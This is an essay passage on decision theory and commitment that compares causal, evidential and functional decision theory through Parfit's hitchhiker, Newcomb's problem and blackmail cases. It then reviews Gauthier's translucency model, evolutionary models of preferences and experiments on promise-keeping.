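Suppose instead that the driver studied the man last week, predicted then whether he would pay, and will act on that prediction today. Signing a contract now cannot change her prediction, so under CDT he has no reason to sign it, even if she is excellent at predicting which people would sign.

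Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, show how this could hurt an agent that can rewrite itself. In their example, an artificial agent trades on the stock market, and a researcher has a copy of its original program. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million. He is cautious, so he will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. After he has copied the program, but before he decides, the agent can make itself unable to pay. He knows this and uses the copy to predict whether it will do so.

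The agent would do best if it were the kind that takes the chance to bind itself. But under CDT it treats the copy's behaviour as settled, because nothing it does now can affect the copy. If the copy leaves itself free to pay, the virus will come anyway, and losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The agent therefore leaves itself free to pay as well. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that if it were certain the copy would leave itself free to pay, it would even give up $49 million to avoid being bound.

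CDT therefore supports binding oneself when doing so can affect a later prediction, but not when the prediction rests on what one was like before. This limitation may matter less for people than for programs, because nobody has a copy of the hitchhiker's mind. But a driver who had known him since school might have formed her opinion of him long before he thought about binding himself.

### Newcomb's problem

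Much of the argument about cases like this grew out of Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person can take either a closed box or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that he would take it alone, and nothing if she predicted that he would take both. Under CDT he takes both, because his choice can't change what is in the closed box. Under EDT he takes only the closed box, because taking it alone is evidence that it contains $1 million. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take only the closed box can expect an average of $990,000, and people who take both can expect $11,000.

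The hitchhiker's choice is closer to a version in which both boxes are transparent. Seeing the million in the box is like arriving in town, and leaving the $1,000 behind is like paying the driver. Under both CDT and EDT, a person who sees two full boxes takes both. Yudkowsky and Soares note that some philosophers agree with taking both boxes but still think the hitchhiker should pay, even though the two problems have the same structure. They suggest that the desert story has moral overtones, because the man would be betraying someone who had saved his life. If so, the feeling that he should pay is weak evidence about what is rational for a man who, by stipulation, cares only about surviving and keeping his money.

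The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends CDT by asking how the predictor could work. A realistic predictor would rely on statistical patterns in people's behavior, and Neal argues that a person facing one should take both boxes. An almost perfect predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts. The person could not then tell whether he was real or simulated, and if he was simulated, his choice would cause the real box to be full or empty. Neal therefore thinks CDT supports taking one box when the predictor is almost perfect.

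By this reasoning, the hitchhiker should keep his money if the driver has only read his face. But if she simulated his whole journey, the man at the cash machine might be the simulation, in which case his paying would get the real hitchhiker rescued. If he cares about the real hitchhiker as much as he does about himself, he should pay under CDT as long as the chance that he is the simulation is more than about one in a thousand.

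### Choosing the output of a calculation

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose functional decision theory (FDT) so that the hitchhiker will pay an ordinary driver too. They treat a decision as the output of a fixed procedure, much as 7,336 is the output of adding 6,288 and 1,048. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both give that answer, though neither affects the other. A driver who accurately predicts what the hitchhiker will do is, in effect, running the same procedure as the hitchhiker.

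The hitchhiker follows these steps:

1. He considers each possible output of his decision procedure for someone who has arrived in town, which here means paying or refusing.
2. For each output, he imagines that his procedure produces it. He also changes whatever depends on that output, including any accurate prediction of it, and leaves everything else as it was.
3. He works out how well things would go for him in each imagined case.
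4. He does whatever goes with the best case.

If he imagines that his procedure leads to refusal, he must also imagine that the driver probably foresaw this and left him in the desert. The three theories therefore give these values when he is standing at the cash machine and the driver is right 99 per cent of the time:

| | Value of paying | Value of refusing | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 999,000 | 1,000,000 | Refuses |
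| EDT | 999,000 | 1,000,000 | Refuses |
| FDT | 989,010 | 10,000 | Pays |

In town, FDT gives the hitchhiker the same values he would have calculated in the desert. He knows he has reached town, but he still counts the cases in which he never got there, because he is choosing what his decision procedure does and the driver's prediction depends on that. He does not believe that paying sends a signal back in time.

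FDT does not treat every correlation this way. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives the example of a parasite that makes people fonder of cats. If someone strokes a cat known to be healthy, that is evidence that he already has the parasite. Under EDT he should leave the cat alone because stroking it would be bad news, but under CDT and FDT he should stroke it. Whether he is infected does not depend on his decision procedure, because the parasite did not infect him by predicting what he would do.

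FDT is closely related to updateless choice, in which a person chooses a policy (a rule that assigns an act to everything he might observe) instead of a single act. He works out which policy is best without taking account of what he has observed, then does what that policy requires in his situation. The hitchhiker's best policy includes "if in town, pay", so he pays. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a policy, although they use the simpler version in most of their paper.

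Soares and Fallenstein separate two ideas that Wei Dai combined in his updateless decision theory of 2009: choosing policies, and treating the choice as the output of a procedure that may also be running elsewhere. A follower of CDT who adopted only the first would pay the driver who reads his face today. But he would be vulnerable to the researcher who had copied his program beforehand, because he would still treat the copy's behaviour as independent of his own.

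Soares and Fallenstein credit Gauthier's 1994 article as a forerunner of the idea of choosing policies. But Gauthier's farmer, like someone who makes a resolute choice, keeps to a plan he actually made. An updateless agent does not need to have made a plan or a promise. Suppose the driver finds the hitchhiker unconscious, concludes from his diary that he would pay, and takes him to hospital. Under FDT, he should pay the driver's bill when he wakes up, although he never agreed to anything.

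But if the driver rescues everybody she finds, he has no reason under FDT to pay her, even if he promised. FDT gives a promise no weight of its own. It supports keeping a promise to people whose behaviour depends on predicting whether it will be kept, so a selfish follower of FDT could still cheat someone who trusted everybody.

### Rational, or usefully irrational?

Kahn's drunk driver gains by becoming irrational, but Yudkowsky and Soares deny that an agent who follows through is irrational. In Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, an agent whose published program will never give in to blackmail is "simply rational". Its refusal comes from the same general rule as its other decisions, so it does not need a separate quirk for dealing with blackmailers, other drivers or people who make unfair offers.

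Yudkowsky and Soares give three main arguments for this. They think that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if one had. Binding takes foresight and can be expensive, while a follower of FDT gets the same benefit without a device. They also argue that a rational person should never expect to be worse off for learning something. But a follower of EDT facing the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold. Without one, he would take both boxes if he saw the million, so the predictor would have left it out.

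The last argument Yudkowsky and Soares give, on which they think the other two depend, is that followers of FDT get more of what they want. They say it would be odd to hide books on the correct theory of rationality from one's children in case the children believed it and did worse. Parfit had already accepted a similar consequence when he allowed that a true theory might be self-effacing. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, some defenders of CDT, including James Joyce and Simon Burgess, also accept that a rational person may want to bind himself now and still reason differently later.

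The argument from binding has the weakness that MacIntosh found in Gauthier's story of the man on the couch. A man who has signed a contract with a $2,000 penalty gains $1,000 by paying the driver, while a man who only behaves as if he had signed it loses $1,000. A critic can therefore say that only the first man has a reason to pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares extend the theory to people who struggle against their own later wishes. Someone would value being fit at 1,000,000, but getting fit takes a few dozen visits to the gym, and she would gain 1,000 from each visit she skipped. Under CDT she skips today's visit, because going today won't make her go next week. Under FDT she notices that next week's decision will be the same as today's, so she should expect to go every week if she goes now. This works only if the weeks are alike, and people can find differences between one occasion and another,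 as Schelling did when he argued with himself about when evening began on Thanksgiving.

### Threats and blackmail

FDT also applies to threats, where it differs from Gauthier's later theory. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a blackmailer has a secret that would cost her and her victim $1 million each if she published it. She wants $1,000 to keep it quiet, and she makes the threat only if she predicts the victim will pay. Once she has made it, she can't call it off, so under CDT the victim should pay $1,000 to avoid losing $1 million.

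Under FDT the victim compares the policies of paying and refusing. If her policy is to pay, she will face the threat and lose $1,000, whereas if it is to refuse, she will face the threat only when the blackmailer misjudges her. If this happens 0.09 per cent of the time, refusing costs her $900 on average, so she refuses, even when she is holding the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. If the chance of a mistake is above one in a thousand, she should pay.

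Under the test Gauthier adopted in 1994, she should pay once she has received this letter, because refusing would leave her worse off than if she had never been disposed to refuse. Paying the driver passes the same test, because it still leaves the hitchhiker far better off than if he had stayed in the desert.

The defender in the demand game is in a similar position to the blackmailer's victim. If fewer than 30 per cent of challengers would misjudge him, he fights under FDT even after a challenger has made her demand, provided that her decision depended on a prediction of what he would do. By the same reasoning, and contrary to Gauthier's view, Kavka's nuclear defender would retaliate if the chance of an attack by someone who had misjudged him was small enough. An agent who follows FDT can therefore make a credible threat without a commitment device, but has to carry it out in the rare case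 where it fails to deter.

### Between binding and choosing

Some philosophers accept that the hitchhiker would do well to pay but explain his paying differently. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes binding as a power to turn one's future self into an automaton that carries out a plan. Schwarz reports that Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne concluded in 2004 that an ideally rational agent needs this power, and he has some sympathy with them. A hitchhiker who had bound himself would pay without deciding to. Schwarz thinks that a rational agent might take one box in Newcomb's problem because he had bound himself, but could never rationally decide to do so.

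An agent can use this power only if he sees the problem coming. According to Schwarz, Wolfgang Spohn (*Reversing 30 Years of Discussion: Why Causal Decision Theorists Should One-Box*) recommends that everyone bind themselves now to take one box, in case they ever face Newcomb's problem. Neal says that, on Spohn's view, a person has in effect decided before the prediction, even if he has not yet considered the question, because thinking about it only reveals what he was already inclined to do. Neal objects that people can reconsider and reach a quite different conclusion. Spohn's view helps the driver only if the man's face in the desert already shows that he would decide to refuse in town.

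Schwarz reports that in 2010 Christopher Meacham compared the claim that rational agents must be able to bind themselves with the claim that they must be able to choose at random, which he thought clearly false. Meacham also considered a "cohesive" theory, under which a person does what he would have bound himself to do, even if he never had the chance. Under Justin Fisher's disposition-based theory, a person chooses the acts that people who do well in his situation are disposed to choose. On both theories the hitchhiker reasons at the cash machine and concludes that he should pay, so he is not an automaton.

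Under Fisher's theory, the hitchhiker imagines being a man with a different disposition, and such a man could easily exist. Under FDT, he instead imagines that a fixed procedure gives an answer it does not give, which is like imagining that 6,288 and 1,048 add up to something other than 7,336.

One can also keep FDT's recommendations and give up the claim that they are about rational choice. On this reading, FDT is a theory of commitment. A person resolves once, as early as he can, to do whatever it would have been good to bind himself to do. When he reaches the cash machine, he can admit that paying is irrational in the ordinary sense and pay anyway, because he has become someone who keeps to that resolution. This reading doesn't require accepting that his choice in town affects what happened in the desert.

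This proposal makes the hitchhiker's behaviour easier to understand, but it gives up what Yudkowsky and Soares most wanted to claim, because the man who pays has made himself irrational in a useful way, as Parfit thought the trustworthy farmer had. The resolution also has to work without a penalty or a drug, and whether anyone can make one that would survive a very large temptation is a question for psychology. As Soares and Fallenstein's example shows, a person following CDT also has no reason to extend the resolution to predictions others made about him before he adopted it, although this would seldom do a human being much harm.

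### Paying when there is nothing left to gain

In *A critique of functional decision theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) tests the theory with a case called Bomb. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and if he takes it he will slowly burn to death. Taking the right box costs him $100. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that he would take the right one. If she had predicted that he would take the left box, she would not have put a bomb in it. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. He will never meet anyone again or face another prediction.

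Under FDT he takes the left box, even though he can see the bomb in it, and burns. MacAskill explains that the agent has to imagine that if his procedure led him to the left box, the predictor would have foreseen this and there would be no bomb. He would then save $100 at a risk of one in a trillion trillion, which is worth it unless he values his life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

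MacAskill argues that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, a person who is certain of his situation and of what each act will bring him should choose the act that brings him the most. Strictly, the principle applies to Bomb only if the man is certain that the bomb will kill him, which MacAskill stipulates.

The hitchhiker also violates this principle when he pays. He knows that he is in town and that he can have either 999,000 or 1,000,000. Anyone who thinks it rational for him to pay has therefore rejected Guaranteed Payoffs, and Bomb differs only in that the agent loses much more by violating it. MacAskill can reply that the principle is right in both cases, and that the hitchhiker is lucky to be someone who will act irrationally.

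A reliable predictor offers a man a bet on a coin toss: she will give him $2 if he wins, and he will give her $1 if he loses. Nobody enforces the bet, but she will pay him if he wins only if she predicts that he would have paid her if he had lost. A man who would pay therefore gains 50 cents on average (0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1). An updateless agent who loses still hands over the dollar, even though he has received nothing and never will, whereas the hitchhiker at least got his lift. Under Gauthier's 1994 test, the man could keep his dollar, because paying leaves him worse off than if he had never made the bet. But the predictor could foresee this too, so she would never have paid him if he had won.

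Defenders of FDT have answered Bomb in posts such as *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* and *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*. The second argues that if the agent and the predictor both depend on the same decision procedure, taking one box in Newcomb's problem must be right. A defender can add that taking the left box in Bomb is an excellent policy when judged before anyone looks inside, since people run far greater risks of a terrible death to save less than $100. MacAskill could accept all this and still deny that it matters to someone who has already looked.

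Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, gives a less exotic example. A man can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and he is certain he will never be in a similar situation again. FDT requires him to refuse, because a man who refuses would probably never have received the threat. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since the man can no longer choose to avoid the threat. But he admits that this is not much of an objection, because neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

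### Who does better?

Yudkowsky and Soares hope to break this deadlock by comparing how well people do under each theory. Schwarz, who had refereed their paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, replies that the result depends on how one measures success. If 1,000 hitchhikers would pay and 1,000 would refuse, and the driver is right 99 per cent of the time about who will pay, then about 990 payers reach town and end up with 999,000 each, while about ten refusers reach town and end up with 1,000,000 each. The refusers do better among the people who face the choice at the cash machine, but the payers do far better among everyone who was dying in the desert.

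Schwarz thinks it is more appropriate to compare how people do in the situations they face, however they got there. He accepts that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulates FDT competing directly with other theories and argues that its advantage is robust. Schwarz can accept this and still hold that the man in town should keep his money.

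Defenders of CDT have long said that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people, so the payers' success proves nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she rewards people for what they will do, whatever reasoning leads them to it. They contrast her with a predictor who gives money only to people who choose the alphabetically first option because it comes first. That predictor rewards a way of deciding, which they consider unfair. They claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem. A fair problem is roughly one where the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem, but they have no formal definition of fairness.

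Schwarz replies with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon fills the closed box only for people who would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new case, but those who would have taken one in the original get $1,000, and those who would have taken both get $1,001,000. Yudkowsky and Soares would call this unfair because the reward depends on what someone would do in a different problem. Schwarz sees no difference, since in both cases a demon favours people with a certain disposition. He concludes that which disposition is better depends on which demon a person is more likely to meet.

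The hitchhiker's case supports FDT here. Arbital points out that the driver, unlike an alien with boxes, has an ordinary selfish reason to reward people who will pay. Lenders and employers have similar reasons, whereas it is hard to think of anyone who would profit from rewarding unreliability. Even so, the value of being someone who pays would depend on how common each kind of predictor is.

### What has to be imagined

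Schwarz also objects that FDT can leave a person worse off because of someone else's decision. A man is considering whether to have a child. He is certain that it would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT led to having no child, his father would probably have had none, and the man would not exist. So, following FDT, he has the child and is miserable, while a follower of CDT in his position stays childless and happy.

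Nobody in this story predicts anything or rewards anyone for being reliable. The problem comes from imagining a change in FDT's output for everyone who uses it. A theory like Fisher's, in which a person imagines a change only in himself, seems to avoid it.

The imagining is also hard to make precise. If FDT leads the hitchhiker to pay, it is mathematically impossible for the same procedure to lead him to refuse. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false assumption. So if the hitchhiker assumes that his procedure leads him to refuse, he can derive both that the driver leaves him behind and that she gives him a lift. FDT needs a rule that allows only the first conclusion.

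Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of such a rule the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They reply that mathematicians can reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and that people have some sense of how others' predictions about them depend on what they will do. They also argue that CDT has a similar difficulty in a deterministic world, where a person has to imagine doing something he cannot do. Schwarz denies this, saying that a follower of CDT who imagines taking one box is imagining a possible situation in which his decision procedure leads him to take one.

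The missing rule matters little in the hitchhiker's case, because everyone can see what a good judge of character would have predicted. It matters more when the other party's reasoning is only partly like the agent's own, as it usually is between neighbours or governments, because the theory does not yet determine how much of the other party's behaviour the agent should imagine changing with his own.

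Schwarz thinks a simpler way to get agents who cooperate and resist blackmail is to keep CDT and change what they care about. A man with enough pride would rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer, so refusing is the best choice for him even after the threat arrives. Similarly, if the hitchhiker would feel worse about cheating the driver than about losing $1,000, he will pay her under CDT. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks this hardly matters because he is unlikely to face that problem.

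## What makes a person's word believable without a device?

The driver who finds the hitchhiker can tell whether people mean what they say, and so can the early farmer's neighbour. Both stories depend on the assumption that some people are disposed to follow through and that others can detect this.

Thomas Hobbes discussed a man he called the Fool, who keeps his agreements only when doing so benefits him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), Hobbes replied that a known promise-breaker will find no allies, but he relied mainly on a sovereign who punishes people for breaking contracts. Most scholars find his reply unsatisfying. Gauthier's answer needs no sovereign, because people will refuse to make agreements with the Fool if they can see what he is like.

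In an early version of this argument, people could see one another's dispositions perfectly. Parfit drew attention to that assumption, and in *Morals by Agreement* Gauthier replaced it with a weaker one. His agents are translucent, meaning that others can detect their dispositions better than by chance but not with certainty.

### How well do others have to see?

Suppose people meet in pairs and each either cooperates or defects. If one defects and the other cooperates, the one who defects gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both cooperate, each gets 2/3, and if both defect, each gets 1/3. A defector always defects. A conditional cooperator, whom Gauthier calls a constrained maximizer, cooperates only with people he takes to be conditional cooperators too.

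Let *r* be the share of conditional cooperators in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other when they meet, and *q* the chance that a defector manages to exploit one. Everybody can count on 1/3 from mutual defection. A conditional cooperator gains another 1/3 whenever he and a fellow cooperator recognise each other, and loses his 1/3 whenever a defector fools him. A defector gains 2/3 whenever he fools a cooperator. Their expected payoffs are therefore:

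conditional cooperator: 1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3

defector: 1/3 + 2*rq*/3

The conditional cooperator does better if *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* is greater than 2*rq*. Dividing by *rq* gives

*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*

*Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) sets out Gauthier's two expected payoffs and his general condition, which reduces to this one when these numbers go in. The ratio *p*/*q* measures how translucent people are, and the ratio they need depends on how many conditional cooperators there are:

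| Share of conditional cooperators | *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 90% | 2.1 |

The ratio must always be above 2, because a defector gains twice as much from fooling a cooperator as each cooperator gains from mutual recognition. The required ratio would be lower if cheating were less tempting. With the harvest game's payoffs and both farmers choosing at the same time, the ratio would only have to exceed about 2.3 when half the farmers were conditional cooperators.

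People must judge character fairly well to reach these ratios. Suppose everyone judges a stranger correctly 80 per cent of the time. Two cooperators then recognise each other 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), while a defector fools a cooperator 20 per cent of the time. The ratio is 3.2, which is enough if at least 46 per cent of people are conditional cooperators. If everyone is right only 70 per cent of the time, the ratio is about 1.6, and defectors do better however many cooperators there are. The hitchhiker's driver needed far less accuracy, partly because only she had to judge.

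The formula leaves out one kind of mistake. A conditional cooperator may trust another who mistakes him for a defector and so defects, which leaves the first with 0 and the second with 1. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) extended Gauthier's model to allow for this accidental exploitation. With the payoffs used here, such accidents help cooperators as a group, because 0 and 1 average 1/2, more than the 1/3 each would get from mutual defection. When these accidents are counted, cooperators with 80 per cent accuracy need to make up only a third of the population.

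Franssen's main objection is harder to answer. He argues that Gauthier's reasoning may apply only to one person joining a population that follows fixed rules and doesn't choose rationally. The newcomer can then treat *r* as given. If everyone is choosing a disposition at once, *r* depends on what they all choose, so nobody can know it beforehand.

The table also shows that cooperation is hard to start, since the required ratio rises without limit as cooperators become rarer. In a thesis on contractarian morality, Murray considers small populations in which people detect dispositions 80 per cent of the time. A lone conditional cooperator among ten defectors loses 0.4 points compared with a defector, while five cooperators gain 3.7 each and ten gain 8.8 each. Two are enough to come out ahead, so the difficulty in his model is persuading the first two. The model is too optimistic because Murray's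 defectors gain nothing when a cooperator misjudges them, whereas Gauthier's gain 2/3.

People who trust everyone make matters worse for others. When Murray adds ten unconditional cooperators to a population of ten conditional cooperators and ten defectors, the defectors score 20, the conditional cooperators 19 and the unconditional cooperators 9. Defectors can exploit people who never check whom they are dealing with, which gives some conditional cooperators a reason to start defecting.

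The philosopher Peter Danielson proposed a disposition that may do better than Gauthier's. His "reciprocal cooperator" cooperates with people who would otherwise defect, but exploits anyone who would cooperate regardless. In one of Murray's mixed populations, reciprocal cooperators score 54.7 and conditional cooperators 53.6. Murray then subtracts points from both for the effort of working out what the other person would do, and subtracts twice as many from reciprocal cooperators because they have more to work out. This puts conditional cooperators ahead by 51.7 to 50.9. He admits that the deductions may be too large. With small enough deductions, the highest-scoring disposition is to be honest only with people who would notice dishonesty.

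All these models also assume that a cooperator can shut out a defector without shutting out everyone else. A farmer can refuse to help one neighbour and still help another. But an athlete who suspects one rival of taking steroids cannot retaliate by taking them without also cheating the other rivals, and a town cannot easily stop one tax evader from using its roads.

### Emotions that are hard to fake

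The economists Jack Hirshleifer, in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), and Robert Frank, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), suggested that emotions dispose people to keep their promises and carry out their threats, and also reveal that disposition to others. A man who will feel guilty if he cheats has a reason to keep his word when nobody is watching, and one who will be furious if someone robs him has a reason to retaliate even when it costs more than he can recover.

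In one of Frank's examples, Smith wants to steal Jones's $200 briefcase. To get it back, Jones would have to spend a day in court and lose $300 in earnings. If Smith thinks Jones cares only about money, he can take the briefcase safely. If he can see that Jones would go to court out of anger, he leaves it alone, and Jones keeps his briefcase and his $300. Guilt helps make promises believable in the same way. If the early farmer would feel guilt worth more than 4 to him for not returning the help, he will return it, and a neighbour who can see this will help him first.

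Guilt and anger can make a person's word believable only if people who don't feel them find them hard to imitate. Blushing, a trembling voice and some facial movements are hard to produce or suppress at will, and psychologists have linked enlarged pupils to deception. A blush might distinguish an honest farmer from a dishonest one when the words "I promise" don't, because anyone can say them.

Frank did not expect cheats to disappear, because checking for signs of honesty takes effort. Using Gauthier's payoffs, suppose someone can find a reliable partner by giving up a tenth of what cooperation is worth. He gets 90 per cent of 2/3 if he checks, and *r* times 2/3 if he trusts whoever comes along, where *r* is the share of people who are reliable. Checking is worthwhile only while more than one person in ten is a cheat. Once there are fewer, people stop checking and cheating becomes profitable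 again. The same thing happens with commitment devices when the other side has to give something up to see them.

A lasting emotional disposition, such as pride or guilt, differs from a deliberate, temporary loss of reason in three ways. A driver who gets drunk before a game of Chicken needs his opponent to notice that evening, whereas a proud man's neighbours may have known about his pride for twenty years. Pride also doesn't wear off as drunkenness does, so a challenger can't outwait it. And guilt leaves a person's other abilities intact, so it could help the early farmer where whisky could not.

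But a person can't switch such a disposition on and off. Parfit's father would not have wanted to be mad for life. Jones may go to court over a briefcase that Smith took by mistake. He may also go to court, and lose money, when Smith stole the briefcase without noticing what sort of man Jones was. If such cases are common enough, Jones would do better with a milder temper.

### What if nobody can see?

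Frank's argument appeals to evolution, and economists have since modelled it. In their models, people act on their preferences, and the material results determine which preferences spread. A man may cooperate because he would hate to cheat, but that hatred becomes more common only if people who feel it have more food, money or children. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) traces the approach to several early papers, including Gary Becker (1976), Hirshleifer (1977) and Frank (1987).

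Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, found that when people meet at random to play a two-person game and can observe each other's preferences, only efficient outcomes can be stable. If they can't observe preferences, a stable outcome has to be a Nash equilibrium of the material game. In Gauthier's game, the efficient outcome is mutual cooperation and the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, so which of the two can be stable depends on whether people can observe each other's preferences.

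If preferences are hidden, partners treat an honest person and a cheat alike. The cheat earns more in every meeting, so honesty dies out. If preferences are visible, a few newcomers can invade a population of defectors by defecting against the natives but cooperating when they recognise one another. They never do worse than the natives and sometimes do better, so they spread. Arthur Robson called this a "secret handshake" in 1990, and *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes it as a way of invading inefficient populations.

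Real people get glimpses of one another's characters. Dekel and colleagues found that even a small chance of seeing the other person's preferences clearly could destabilize an inefficient equilibrium. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, called this result surprising and showed that it depends on the signal being clear. If the signal is almost uninformative, all strict Nash equilibria (those in which anyone who changed his plan would do worse) remain stable, however often people receive it.

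Gauthier's formula helps to explain the difference. Newcomers with a secret handshake are rare, so *r* is close to zero and they need a very large ratio of *p* to *q*. If they cooperate only after a perfectly clear view, *q* is zero, and they meet the requirement even if *p* is tiny. If their view is always blurred, *q* is nearly as large as *p*, so the ratio is close to 1 and defectors exploit them. A rare honest type therefore does better with a clear view in one meeting out of a hundred than with a blurred view in all of them.

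Cheats may also evolve to look honest, a possibility left out of models that assume preferences are visible. People who can choose their partners have more protection than people who meet at random. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* argues that models of how preferences evolve are incomplete unless they explain how preferences affect who deals with whom. Honest people who prefer one another's company can benefit from cooperating with each other. But when they can't observe one another's preferences, they may need a much stronger attachment to their own kind to keep everybody else out, in which case the trait that succeeds is partly clannishness.

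Evolution doesn't have to work through feelings, either. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* notes that models like Dekel and colleagues' assume everyone does whatever best satisfies their preferences, given what they expect the other person to do. If some agents can commit to an act regardless of what they expect, caring about others is no longer the only stable strategy. An agent who just keeps his word might do as well as one who would feel guilty about breaking it.

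### Do people keep promises, and can others tell?

Charness and Dufwenberg's *Promises and Partnership* (2006) tested promises in a game much like Hume's harvest. Player A could stay out, which gave both players $5, or rely on player B. If A relied on B, B could take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave A $12 five times out of six. Because of the die, an A who got nothing couldn't be sure B had cheated. The players were anonymous and played once, so B had no reputation to protect.

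When the players couldn't communicate, 56 per cent of As relied on B, and 44 per cent of Bs chose to roll. When B could first send A a written message, the figures rose to 74 and 67 per cent. A got $5 by staying out. An A who relied on B could expect $10 if B rolled and nothing otherwise, which averaged about $4.40 without messages and about $6.70 with them. Relying on B was therefore profitable on average when B could send a message, even though nothing forced Bs to keep their promises.

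Charness and Dufwenberg explained this by guilt. On their account, B dislikes letting A down, and a promise matters because it raises what B thinks A expects. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, tried to separate this motive from a preference for keeping one's word. Pairs of participants exchanged messages before they knew which of them would make the decision. Vanberg then gave half of the deciders a new partner. These deciders could see what someone else had promised the new partner, who did not know about the switch and so had the same expectations as before.

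Roughly three quarters of those who had made a promise chose to roll for their original partner, while a little over half did so for a new partner who had received a promise from someone else. If people only wanted to avoid disappointing others, the two rates should have been the same. Vanberg concluded that people also care about keeping their own word.

Later work suggests that expectations matter too. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and Expectations*, changed what people thought their partners expected and found that people were more likely to keep a promise when they thought their partner was counting on it. A person may therefore feel less bound by his word when he thinks nobody believed it, which would be a problem for the early farmer if his neighbour were distrustful.

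The Bs in these experiments gave up only a few dollars or euros, and a quarter to a third of people still took the money. They also communicated in writing, so nobody could see whether they blushed. In *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) let strangers talk in small groups for half an hour before they played a prisoner's dilemma in private. Each player predicted what the others would do. More than half of the people whom others expected to defect did, compared with about a quarter of all players.

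That is much better than chance, but the players did not have to pick out defectors who had practised deceiving people. Someone might also reveal in a short conversation what he intends to do in this game without revealing whether he would keep his word if he had more to lose by keeping it. The result fits Gauthier's description of people as "translucent", but it doesn't show that ordinary people reach the ratio of 3 that his argument requires when the population is evenly divided.

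People may cooperate because they think others can see through them, whether or not this is true. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) models a player who thinks that if he switches from cooperating to defecting, his partner may sense it and defect too. With Gauthier's payoffs, a player who is sure that his partner means to cooperate gets 2/3 if he also cooperates. If he switches to defecting and his partner notices with probability *a*, his expected payoff is *a*/3 + (1 − *a*), or 1 − 2*a*/3. He should therefore cooperate if he thinks his partner is more likely than not to notice.

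Capraro and Halpern show that this assumption reproduces many of the patterns found in experiments, including some on contributing to a common fund. But it is an odd explanation for behavior in games that strangers play anonymously through computers, where they can't sense anything about each other. Players might be bringing a habit from ordinary life, where guilt often shows. If so, they should cooperate less as they get used to anonymity, whereas Vanberg's promise-keepers should show no such decline.

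### Building the disposition

Someone who lacks the disposition to follow through may be able to acquire it through practice. In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), the psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that willpower comes largely from treating each choice as a precedent. A person who gives in today has less reason to expect to hold out tomorrow, so today's choice affects more than today's reward.

An example is the man who halves the value of every later reward, and so took 10 on day 1 instead of waiting for 15 on day 2. Suppose he will face the same choice on two later occasions and expects to repeat whatever he chooses now. Always taking the smaller reward is worth 10 + 5 + 5, or 20. Always waiting is worth 7.5 + 7.5 + 7.5, or 22.5, so he waits, though he is as impatient as before. With only one later occasion, both totals would be 15.

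Ainslie compares this to bargaining between a person's successive selves, each of whom will cooperate only if he expects the later ones to do the same. This bargaining works best with a clear rule, as Schelling found with tobacco. Someone who resolves to keep only important promises can decide, when the time comes, that this one isn't important. But if he resolves to keep every promise, he may become so afraid of setting a precedent that he keeps a promise even when everyone would release him from it.

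A forum discussion, *How can humans make precommitments?*, offers similar advice, though only as its contributors' opinions. One recommends that a person start with very small commitments, such as what to have for lunch, make only those he is sure he can keep, and tell himself aloud after each success that he always follows through. Another says that breaking one commitment will lead both the person and everyone else to expect him to break the next.

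That gives the early farmer a reason to return his neighbour's help even though he is leaving for Florida. If he doesn't, his new neighbours will never hear about it, but he will know, and he may find it harder to give them a sincere assurance. The reason disappears if this is the last promise he will ever make, because a precedent is worth keeping only for the sake of later choices. The same contributor sees this problem in nuclear retaliation, which may be the last thing a government ever does, and appeals instead to honour and the desire for revenge. Feelings such as guilt and anger can still influence a last choice.

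### Is this only a taste for honesty?

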